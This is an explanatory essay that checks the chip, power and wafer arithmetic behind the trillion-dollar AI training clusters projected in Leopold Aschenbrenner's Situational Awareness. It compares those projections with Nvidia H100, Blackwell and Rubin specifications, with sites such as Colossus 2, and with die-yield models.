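# How many chips the trillion-dollar clusters in Situational Awareness would need

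## The projected clusters and the hardware inside them

A training cluster is a large group of specialized chips that work together to train one AI model, along with the buildings, network and power supply that keep them running. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series of essays about the coming decade of AI, projects that the largest cluster in 2028 would have the computing power of about 10 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time of writing, and would draw 10 gigawatts of electricity. The largest cluster in 2030 would be ten times larger and cost more than $1 trillion. Building either one would take a noticeable share of the world's chip production, which can be roughly estimated from these figures.

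Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, after about a year, and he published the 165-page series that June. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), thought it a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling each other, but warned that much of it was speculation. He also gains financially if investors believe in the buildout, which is one reason to check his arithmetic against other people's numbers. Sharon Goldman (2026), a reporter at Fortune, describes how he turned the essays into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, the fund managed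 more than $20 billion until losses on AI stocks forced it to sell most of its public holdings in the summer of 2026. It still manages more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI developer Anthropic.

The projection comes from one chapter of the series, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Each new generation of models needs a much bigger cluster than the last, and in Aschenbrenner's view every tenfold increase in spending has so far earned enough to justify the next. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft could plausibly reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about 2026, and that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of American GDP. For comparison, he notes that British investors put the equivalent of 40 percent of a year's GDP into railways over the 1840s. He considers electric power probably the biggest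 supply obstacle and chips a smaller one, and thinks industry can overcome both. He wants the clusters in the United States or allied democracies for security reasons.

Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The trillion-dollar cluster might be used to train and run superintelligence, or it might be needed for AGI if AGI proves harder to build than he expects.

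### The largest training cluster

The table below, one of two in the chapter, follows the largest single training cluster, starting with the one OpenAI used for GPT-4. An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, and its size depends on the arithmetic precision used to compare chips.

| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparison for the power |
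|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | ~10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | +1 OOM | ~100,000 | billions of dollars | ~100 MW | ~100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | +2 OOMs | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | +3 OOMs | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| ~2030 | +4 OOMs | ~100 million | $1 trillion or more | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

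One rule generates the rows. Aschenbrenner assumes that the computing power of the largest cluster grows by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2 each year and of ten every two years:

H100-equivalents = 10,000 × 10^(0.5 × years since 2022)

Situational Awareness starts from outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100. An H100 has two to three times the performance of an A100, so the GPT-4 cluster was equivalent to between about 8,000 and 12,500 H100s, which the paper rounds to 10,000. For the power column, it multiplies the number of H100-equivalents by one kilowatt.

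*Situational Awareness* takes its growth rate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI's data show the computation used to train leading models growing by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year over a decade and a half. Training computation can grow because runs last longer, as well as because the hardware improves or expands. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a third of the growth came from longer training and the rest from more and better chips. On that split, half an OOM a year of training computation would mean only about a third of an OOM a year of hardware. But training computation has also grown faster than *Situational Awareness* assumed. *Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at 0.7 OOMs a year since 2020.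 If the split still holds, hardware accounts for two thirds of that, or a little under 0.5 OOMs a year. The paper's rule of half an OOM a year for clusters would then be about right, because treating all growth in computation as hardware growth nearly offsets underestimating how fast computation grew.

So far the largest sites have kept up with the formula. The biggest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. The formula starts from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and gives 1.3 million for November 2026. The next few years look less certain. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, when the formula gives about 5 million. Someone else may build a larger site by then. A data center's total capacity is also only an upper limit on what it devotes to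 training one model.

Aschenbrenner calls both tables rough, back-of-the-envelope calculations, and says it would be well within the error bars if $1 trillion bought +4.5 OOMs rather than +4. Half an OOM is a factor of three, so the trillion-dollar cluster could hold over 300 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million. This margin comes mostly from prices. His $1 trillion figure assumes that the computing power a dollar buys improves by about 35 percent a year. Epoch AI measures 49 percent a year since 2023, which favors the larger cluster. He also expects construction to get more expensive because developers will have to build new power plants instead of renting old ones. That could shrink the cluster, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Any count of chips for 2030 is subject to this factor-of-three uncertainty, which is bigger than most of the refinements one could make to chip sizes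 or factory yields.

He is also unsure whether the cluster would be in one place. Developers might spread training across a hundred sites, which would make the power far easier to find but leave the number of chips about the same.

### World investment and chip output

The other table covers worldwide AI spending, including competing companies' clusters and the chips that run finished models for customers (inference). An accelerator is a packaged chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU.

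| Year | Annual AI investment | Accelerator shipments, in H100-equivalents | Power as share of US electricity production | Chips as share of TSMC's current leading-edge wafer production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 4 times current capacity |

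The 2030 shipments differ slightly between editions. The Situational Awareness website has "many" hundreds of millions, and the PDF drops the word.

Aschenbrenner assumes that total investment doubles every year, so it grows about fourfold between rows (slightly less in the first step, from $150 billion to $500 billion). He offers this as a best guess rather than a measured trend. He has total investment growing more slowly than the largest cluster because he expects the industry to consolidate, with a few leading developers putting a rising share of the world's chips into their biggest clusters. Epoch AI describes AI capital expenditure as already approaching $1 trillion a year, about twice his figure for 2026.

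The electricity share only gives a sense of scale, since many of the chips would run outside the United States. The wafer share compares future demand with the 2024 leading-edge capacity of TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. "Leading-edge" refers to TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes, and Aschenbrenner counts three families of them, labeled 7, 5 and 3 nanometers. He estimates about 150,000 wafers a month for 7 nanometers, 150,000 for 5 and 100,000 for 3, which adds up to 400,000 a month, or 4.8 million a year. A stricter definition that left out the 7-nanometer family would cut the total to 250,000 a month and raise every percentage in the column by more than half.

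### From wafer to data center

Accelerators start as wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. The factory, or fab, deposits a film on the wafer, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeats the cycle until the wafer carries complete circuits. According to IAPS, this takes hundreds of individual steps. Because the machines process a whole wafer at a time, the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers started per month rather than chips.

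Another plant then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies and tests them. The share that work is called the yield. Large dies cost more because fewer fit on a wafer and each one is more likely to contain a defect. The H100's die is very large. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists it at 814 square millimeters, made on a TSMC process from the 5-nanometer family. Aschenbrenner assumes that each wafer produces about 35 H100s.

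A logic die does the arithmetic but can hold only a little data, so it needs fast memory right beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies connected vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists the standard H100 with 80 gigabytes in five stacks. Photographs of the chip show six stacks around the die, but IAPS explains that Nvidia enables only five in most versions. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator, and it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

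Packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and stacks sit side by side on a shared layer of silicon called an interposer, whose fine wiring carries data between them. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects the whole assembly to a circuit board. CoWoS lines are separate from the fabs that make logic dies, so one can run short of capacity while the other has some to spare.

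Newer accelerators put more into each package. Nvidia's Rubin, its chip for 2026, has two logic dies made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process and 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That is 3.6 times the memory of an H100. A Rubin rack holds 72 packages. HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip* reported that Nvidia was counting dies and would call the rack NVL144, but Nvidia calls it NVL72 in its own technical account of the platform. Mixing the two conventions makes a chip count wrong by a factor of two. Here, one Rubin means one package.

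The rack also contains general-purpose processors, network chips and cooling, and the data center adds more networking, storage, power equipment and the building. Epoch AI's estimates of chip production costs likewise exclude everything at the rack level and above. They cover the logic die, packaging, HBM and board. A count of accelerators alone also somewhat understates the number of wafers a cluster needs, because Rubin is one of seven chips that Nvidia designed for the system, and the other six use silicon too.

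### Three ways to fill the cluster

The number of physical chips in a cluster depends on which chip it uses, and nobody would build the 2030 cluster from H100s, a 2022 design. Three cases cover the range. In the H100 case, the cluster uses actual H100s, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. In the Rubin-by-compute case, it has the computing power given in the table but uses Rubin packages, about 2 million in 2028 and 20 million in 2030. In the Rubin-by-power case, it uses as many Rubin packages as 10 gigawatts can run in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030, about 3.5 million and 35 million, which provides more computing power than the table lists. This last case follows Aschenbrenner's remark that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, he would expect developers to use the same power and get more computation out of it. Rubin will also be an old design by 2030, but its specifications are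 public. At 72 packages to a rack, 20 million of them would fill about 280,000 racks.

The essays give testable figures for logic chips. Besides the wafer estimates, Aschenbrenner gives the size and price of a new TSMC "Gigafab" (100,000 wafers a month for around $20 billion) and estimates that TSMC would need dozens of them to make hundreds of millions of AI chips a year. He describes HBM and CoWoS only qualitatively, without estimating how many stacks of memory or wafers' worth of packaging either cluster would need. He says both are already key bottlenecks, expects them to be the main limit on chip output in the near term, and notes that there is less existing capacity to divert because they are more specialized to AI than logic fabs are. He also calls them comparatively "easy" to expand.

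## How many accelerators each cluster contains

The number of physical chips in each of Aschenbrenner's clusters is the H100-equivalents in his table divided by the number of H100s that one newer chip is worth. That divisor depends on the kind of arithmetic used for the comparison. Nvidia's Rubin is worth about four H100s in one kind and nearly nine in another, so the same 2030 cluster could hold 25 million Rubin packages or 11 million.

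### What an H100-equivalent measures

Epoch AI defines the unit by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPU v7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

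The number of bits is how much space a chip uses for each number. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but 8-bit numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less wiring to move, so a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The comparison also has to use "dense" speeds. Nvidia often advertises speeds with sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if enough of the model's numbers are zero. Nvidia's H100 product page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, which is also the figure in *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a data sheet from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Dividing Rubin's dense speed by the H100's sparse speed would make a cluster seem to need twice as many Rubins.

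Aschenbrenner doesn't specify a precision. The published peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic are 312 trillion operations a second for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100, or 3.2 times as many. At that ratio, the 25,000 A100s in GPT-4's cluster are worth about 7,900 H100s, rather than the 10,000 he assumed. Starting from 7,900 would lower every row of his table by a fifth and leave the 2030 cluster with 79 million H100-equivalents. But real training falls short of peak speed, and Situational Awareness puts the H100 at only about twice the A100 without 8-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand is a fair round number, and a fifth is small next to the factor of three that Aschenbrenner allows on the 2030 cluster.

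### Chip speeds and power

Many of the largest sites today use Blackwell, the Nvidia generation between the H100 and Rubin. Nvidia sells it in racks of 72 packages, first as the GB200 and then as the GB300. The table gives dense speeds in trillions of operations a second. The Blackwell rows come from two more SemiAnalysis data sheets, *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* and *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and the Rubin speeds come from Nvidia.

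| Accelerator | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Worth in H100s, 16-bit | Worth in H100s, 8-bit | Power per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 | 1.37 kW |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.87 kW |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.12 kW |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 2.6–3.2 kW |

For the H100 and Blackwell, the power column includes each chip's share of the server's other processors, the networking and the cooling. The Rubin figure covers only the rack. Hashrate Index, a site that follows computing hardware, puts a Rubin rack at about 190 kilowatts in its efficient setting and 230 kilowatts in its fast one, or 2.6 and 3.2 kilowatts for each of the rack's 72 packages.

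Precision doesn't affect the count of Blackwell chips, which are worth 2.5 H100s at either precision, but it does affect the count of Rubin chips. Rubin's 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times Blackwell's, while its 8-bit speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's. The gap exists because Nvidia changed its design priorities. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explains that Nvidia optimized the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic and the H100 generation for 8-bit, but cares mostly about 4-bit and 6-bit with Rubin.

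Epoch AI's own site estimates follow the 8-bit convention. In *AI data centers updates*, its latest projection for a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is 196,800 Rubins and 202,000 B300s (the packages inside GB300 racks), which add up to 2.25 million H100-equivalents. The B300s account for about 510,000 of those, leaving 1.74 million for the Rubins, or 8.8 per Rubin.

### From H100-equivalents to packages

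The H100 case needs no conversion. However, the chips would draw more than the 10 and 100 gigawatts in the table, because each would use 1.37 kilowatts and Aschenbrenner allowed only one kilowatt per chip.

The Rubin-by-compute case keeps the table's computing power and divides by Rubin's worth in H100s. The answer depends on the precision:

| Basis | H100s per Rubin | Packages in 2028 | Packages in 2030 |
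|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.0 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| Round figure for the case | 5 | 2 million | 20 million |
| 8-bit | 8.8 | 1.1 million | 11 million |
| 4-bit | 17.7 | 0.6 million | 6 million |

The 4-bit row compares Rubin's dense 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, because the H100 has no 4-bit circuits and so processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones.

In March 2026 Patel put Rubin's 16-bit speed at "5,000 or so" teraflops. At that speed each package would equal five H100s, and the 2028 cluster would need 2 million packages. Nvidia's published figure of 4,000 raises the count to 2.5 million. Two million is still a reasonable middle value, and if anything a high one, because a developer who trained on Rubin only at 16 bits would leave most of the chip's capability unused.

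Peak speed also leaves out memory and networking, which limit how much of the arithmetic a real model can use. Large models run across many chips, and Patel points out that every transfer between chips takes time and power. He says Blackwell's lead over the H100 generation on two recent models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek, is much bigger than the raw speeds suggest. For Rubin, Nvidia projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month would take a quarter as many packages as with the GB200. The model in that projection is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its parameters at a time. If the projection held for other models, a Rubin would be worth about ten H100s and the 2028 cluster would need 1 million. Because Nvidia sells the chips and chose the workload, 1 million is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

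The Rubin-by-power case calculates the number of packages from electricity use. At 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per package, racks drawing one gigawatt hold between 310,000 and 380,000 Rubin packages. The case uses 350,000 per gigawatt, which gives 3.5 million packages for 10 gigawatts and 35 million for 100.

Nvidia gives a higher figure of 40,000 Rubins for a 100-megawatt data center, or 400,000 per gigawatt. That allows 2.5 kilowatts per package, slightly less than a rack needs even in its efficient setting, so Nvidia presumably expects that the racks won't all draw full power at once. But Aschenbrenner's gigawatts cover the whole data center, including cooling, which leaves less power for the chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes that a building's peak draw is about 1.2 times that of its computing hardware at companies such as Google and Amazon, and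 1.4 times elsewhere. At the lower ratio, 10 gigawatts leaves 8.3 for the hardware, enough for 2.6 to 3.2 million Rubins, so the 3.5 million in this case is somewhat high.

The same number of packages would provide more computing at lower precision. The 2028 cluster would have 14 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision or 31 million at 8-bit, and the 2030 cluster would have 140 million or 310 million. The 310 million figure is half an order of magnitude above the one in Aschenbrenner's table, a difference within his margin of error.

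Both Rubin cases probably overstate the number of packages in 2030, because developers will have better chips by then. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied more than 500 systems built since 2019. They found that the computing power of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Extending those trends to June 2030, they project a cluster of 2 million chips that draws 9 gigawatts.

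Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster will need about 2 million packages, a tenth of the 20 million in the Rubin-by-compute case. Part of the gap comes from slower growth. If the leading cluster's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year from that of Colossus, the largest system in their data, it would reach about 25 million H100-equivalents by June 2030, a quarter of what Aschenbrenner projects. The rest comes from faster chips, each equivalent to about 12 H100s at 16-bit precision. With chips that fast, Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100-equivalents would take about 8 million packages.

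Growth in the largest sites has since sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate.

### The largest sites from 2024 to 2026

The 2026 row of Aschenbrenner's table, which lists a cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents drawing 1 gigawatt, provides a check on the method. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell package, the cluster would need about 400,000 packages. Based on SemiAnalysis's power figures, these would draw between 740 and 840 megawatts, which is less than the 1 gigawatt in the table.

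OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is very close to this. Epoch AI estimates that on November 1, 2026, the site reached 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts, with 302,400 B300s. Those B300s would supply 764,000 of the H100-equivalents. The other 255,000 are consistent with about 100,000 Blackwell packages from earlier phases, which brings the site's total to roughly 403,000 packages. Some of this agreement is automatic, because Epoch AI calculates a site's power from its chips whenever it knows which chips are there.

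SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is a better test because the chip count comes from the company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a SpaceX stock-market filing that lists about 110,000 GB200 processors drawing 210 megawatts, then 110,000 GB300s drawing 220 megawatts, then at least 220,000 more GB300s drawing over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI concluded from the cooling equipment and gas turbines on the site that all three groups were probably running by mid-June 2026. They total 440,000 packages, or 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

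The word "processor" in the filing could mean a single Blackwell package or a module with two packages and one general-purpose processor, since Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for the module. If it meant the module, Colossus 2 would have twice as many accelerators, or 220,000 packages. The power figures rule this out, because 210 megawatts would supply only about 950 watts per package, and SemiAnalysis rates the package alone at 1,200 watts.

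Epoch AI put the site's IT power, the capacity needed for the computing hardware, at 946 megawatts for June. Including cooling, the whole site might need about 1.3 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner's figure of 1 gigawatt for 1 million H100-equivalents lies between the two and is a good approximation of either.

The site has grown since. Epoch AI now estimates that it has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would take about 580,000 Blackwell packages. Cleanview, which studied the site's power supply from satellite images, counts roughly 550,000. In 2024 Aschenbrenner cited a rumor that a cluster of similar size, with 1 gigawatt of power and 1.4 million H100-equivalents, would be built in Kuwait around 2026.

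| Date | Cluster or site | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | ~25,000 | ~10,000 | ~10 MW |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | ~100,000 | 100,000 | — |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | ~200,000 | 200,000 | ~300 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | ~440,000 | 1.11 million | 946 MW (IT) |
| November 2026 | Stargate Abilene | ~403,000 | 1.02 million | 824 MW (IT) |
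| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 550,000–580,000 | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW (IT) |

The 2024 row of Aschenbrenner's table is also accurate about chips, at 100,000 H100-equivalents, but its power figure of 100 megawatts is too low. Pilz and colleagues estimate 300 megawatts for the 200,000 chips at Colossus 1, so 100,000 would have needed about 150 megawatts.

Sites run by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta held the record at times between the two Colossus data centers. The choice of chip affects how much computing power a site gets from its electricity. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, draws 1,037 megawatts, more than Abilene, but has a fifth less computing power, at 818,000 H100-equivalents.

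In June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 18 times as many accelerators as GPT-4's cluster, and each was eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Reaching 20 million packages by August 2030 from Colossus 2's current size would take a 35-fold increase in under four years, on top of the gain from switching to Rubin.

### One site and one training run

A data center can contain many more chips than are used to train any one model. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an operator or hardware owner. The buildings may not be networked together. Three companies use Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. Epoch AI's estimate does not imply that any of them trains a model on all 440,000 packages counted there in June.

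In a footnote, Situational Awareness says that only about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100s, or 13 percent, were in its largest training clusters, and that most of the rest ran finished models. Aschenbrenner thought Meta's demand for running models was unusually heavy, but he expected this use to take a strong majority of all AI chips eventually.

The clusters in Situational Awareness are also bigger than a single training run needs. Situational Awareness prices the GPT-4 cluster at $500 million, well above the often-quoted $100 million for renting the chips during training, because a developer also needs them for trial experiments, failed runs and other models. The three cases count all the chips in such a cluster but leave out any others that the same company uses to serve customers.

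A developer can also link several sites for one training run, which may be the only way to reach 10 gigawatts by 2028. The largest planned data center that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 gigawatts of IT power when it is finished that year. That is enough for about 800,000 Rubins, less than a quarter of the 3.5 million in the Rubin-by-power case. Larger sites could still be built in time, because Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started, and Patel says Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months.

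Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that the largest single training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend continued. Aschenbrenner's formula gives about 4 million for the same date. At 8-bit precision, 2.5 million H100-equivalents is about 280,000 Rubins, which would fit in a site with less than a gigawatt of power.

### Accelerators in 2028 and 2030

In the Rubin-by-compute case, the ranges in parentheses run from the estimate at 8-bit precision to the estimate at 16-bit precision. In the Rubin-by-power case, they run from the estimate for the faster rack setting with 20 percent overhead to the estimate based on Nvidia's figure of 400,000 packages per gigawatt.

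| Case | Accelerators in 2028 | Accelerators in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 million | 100 million |
| Rubin-by-compute | 2 million (1.1–2.5 million) | 20 million (11–25 million) |
| Rubin-by-power | 3.5 million (2.6–4 million) | 35 million (26–40 million) |

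## How many logic wafers each cluster needs

The number of logic wafers needed is the number of accelerators divided by how many working accelerators TSMC gets from each wafer. Situational Awareness gives a figure of "roughly 35 H100s per wafer" in a footnote, and uses it to estimate that the world's AI chips took 150,000 to 300,000 wafers in 2024. At 35 per wafer, the H100 case needs about 286,000 wafers in 2028 and 2.86 million in 2030. A wafer produces only about six Rubins, so the Rubin cases need more wafers than the H100 case despite using far fewer chips.

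### Checking the 35 H100s per wafer

The footnote doesn't explain where 35 comes from, but geometry sets an upper limit. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on chip design, estimates how many dies fit on a round wafer with this formula:

dies per wafer = π × D × (D ÷ 4A − 1 ÷ √(2A))

D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. When the formula is multiplied out, the term with 4A is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, which is 86.8 for an 814-square-millimeter H100 die on a 300-millimeter wafer. The term with the square root subtracts the 23.4 dies lost at the edge because rectangles don't fill a circle. That leaves about 63 candidate dies, so 35 finished H100s per wafer would mean that about 55 percent of the candidates are usable.

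Defects, such as a speck of dust or a flaw in one layer, account for much of the loss. If they fall at random, the share of dies with none is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

The H100's die covers 8.14 square centimeters, so a yield of 55 percent corresponds to about 0.07 defects per square centimeter, or roughly 50 on the whole wafer. At the same density, 93 percent of one-square-centimeter dies would be perfect. Small changes in defect density have a large effect on the yield of big dies. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, only 44 percent of H100 dies would be perfect, or 28 per wafer.

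Real defects tend to cluster, which helps, because several can land on one die and spare its neighbors. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, uses a formula that allows for this:

yield = (1 + defects per cm² × die area ÷ c)^(−c)

A smaller c means the defects are more clustered. With c at 3 and the same 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the yield rises from 44 to 49 percent, which gives 31 perfect dies per wafer.

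A die doesn't have to be perfect to be sold, however. The H100's die has 144 identical processing blocks. According to Nvidia's white paper on the chip, the version for large servers uses 132 of them and the plug-in card version uses 114. The server version also uses only 10 of the die's 12 memory controllers and 50 of its 60 megabytes of cache. If a defect is in a processing block, Nvidia can turn that block off and sell the chip as normal. Even a perfect die has 12 working blocks turned off, so buyers get 132 either way. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the same practice in Vera, the general-purpose processor (CPU) that accompanies Rubin. Vera's die has 91 cores, and Nvidia sells it with 88 of them turned on.

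*Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) simulates this effect and separates a chip's baseline yield from its effective yield with spare parts. The H100's effective yield isn't public. For illustration, if half of the die's area had spares, only defects in the other half would ruin it. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the yield would then rise from 44 to 67 percent, or from 28 usable dies per wafer to 42.

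Some good dies fail before they become finished accelerators. *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies the die yield by separate yields for the wafer, the packaging and the final test. If those steps lost one chip in six, 42 good dies would become 35 finished H100s.

The footnote's figure is therefore plausible, though only TSMC and Nvidia could confirm it. At 28 to 42 finished chips per wafer, the 2028 cluster would need 240,000 to 360,000 wafers, and the 2030 cluster ten times as many. Even if every die worked, 10 million H100s would take about 160,000 wafers.

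### Wafers per gigawatt of Rubin

The best public figures for Rubin are per gigawatt of data center capacity. Patel estimates that each gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers of N3 and 6,000 of N5 (TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer process families), not counting memory. At that rate, a 10-gigawatt cluster would take 550,000 N3 wafers and 60,000 N5 wafers, and a 100-gigawatt cluster would take 5.5 million and 600,000.

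The Rubin-by-compute case has fewer packages. Its 2 million Rubins in 2028 amount to 5.7 gigawatts, at 350,000 packages per gigawatt, and need about 310,000 N3 wafers and 34,000 N5 wafers. The 20 million Rubins in 2030 need ten times as many of each.

Dividing 350,000 packages by 55,000 wafers gives 6.4 Rubins per N3 wafer. This figure depends somewhat on how many packages a gigawatt can run. Chu and colleagues estimate that a Rubin rack uses 180 to 220 kilowatts, slightly below the Hashrate Index figures. A gigawatt of racks would then hold 330,000 to 400,000 packages, and each wafer would supply 6.0 to 7.3 of them.

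A separate calculation in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) leads to the same number. If smartphone companies gave up a quarter of their 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, TSMC could use those wafers, about 109,000, to make roughly 700,000 more Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, Patel's 55,000 wafers would make 352,000 Rubins.

The match supports pairing 350,000 packages with 55,000 wafers, but it isn't independent evidence for the wafer count. SemiAnalysis published both estimates in the same month and may have used the same production model for both.

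Chiam and colleagues also estimate that the same 109,000 wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips, or about 14 per wafer. Each chip has about 2.3 times the compute of an H100, so a 2028 cluster of TPUs would need about 4.3 million chips, or 320,000 wafers. That is close to the wafer counts for the H100 and for the Rubin estimate based on compute.

### Why a wafer makes only six Rubins

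The machines that print circuits onto a wafer expose an area of 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, according to Patel, which limits an ordinary die to 858 square millimeters. The H100's die is already close to that limit, so Nvidia gets more silicon into each Rubin package by joining two dies that are each about as large as the machines allow.

If each die measures 825 square millimeters, 62 fit on a wafer, enough for 31 Rubins if every die works. At the H100's implied yield of 55 percent, the wafer has 34 good dies, enough for 17 Rubins. This assumes the packaging plant tests the dies first and pairs only good ones. If it paired them without testing, 30 percent of the pairs would have two good dies.

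The other chips in the system explain part of the remaining difference. A Rubin rack has 36 Vera CPUs and 36 switch chips that connect its 72 accelerators. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC makes both the CPUs and the switches on N3. Vera's main die is about as large as one of Rubin's. Chu and colleagues describe the switch as a single die but don't give its size. If the switch is equally large, the rack has 216 large N3 dies, of which 144 are for the accelerators. That is three dies per Rubin instead of two, so a wafer supplies enough for 11 Rubins instead of 17.

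The switches between racks, the signal processors in the newest optical links, and the smaller dies in Vera's package also use N3. Patel doesn't say which chips use the N5 wafers. They could include the network adapters (two per Rubin) and the BlueField-4 data processor, which reuses the CPU die from Nvidia's previous generation.

Smaller chips probably don't explain all of the drop from 11 to 6.4. A gigawatt of Rubin racks needs about 1.05 million large dies, counting the switches as large, and 55,000 wafers have room for 3.4 million, so only 31 percent would need to work. That yield corresponds to about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, twice the density that the 35-per-wafer figure implies for the H100, with no allowance for spares.

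Yields may be that low. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model for multi-die chips, notes that newer processes have more defects than mature ones, and Rubin is Nvidia's first data center accelerator on N3. But TSMC has shipped N3 wafers since 2023, and Chiam and colleagues say it refined the process after a troubled first version. Patel may also count N3 chips that the published descriptions of the rack leave out. The public figures don't show how much of the gap comes from low yields and how much from uncounted chips.

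A gigawatt of Rubins and their companion chips takes 55,000 N3 wafers, while a gigawatt of H100s takes about 21,000 wafers at 35 dies per wafer. Rubin's higher power use isn't the cause, because the number of accelerator dies per gigawatt is nearly the same. A gigawatt runs about 730,000 H100s at 1.37 kilowatts each, with one large die apiece, or 350,000 Rubins, with two large dies apiece. The essay's method leaves out the CPUs and switches that an H100 cluster would also need, so the H100 totals are somewhat low.

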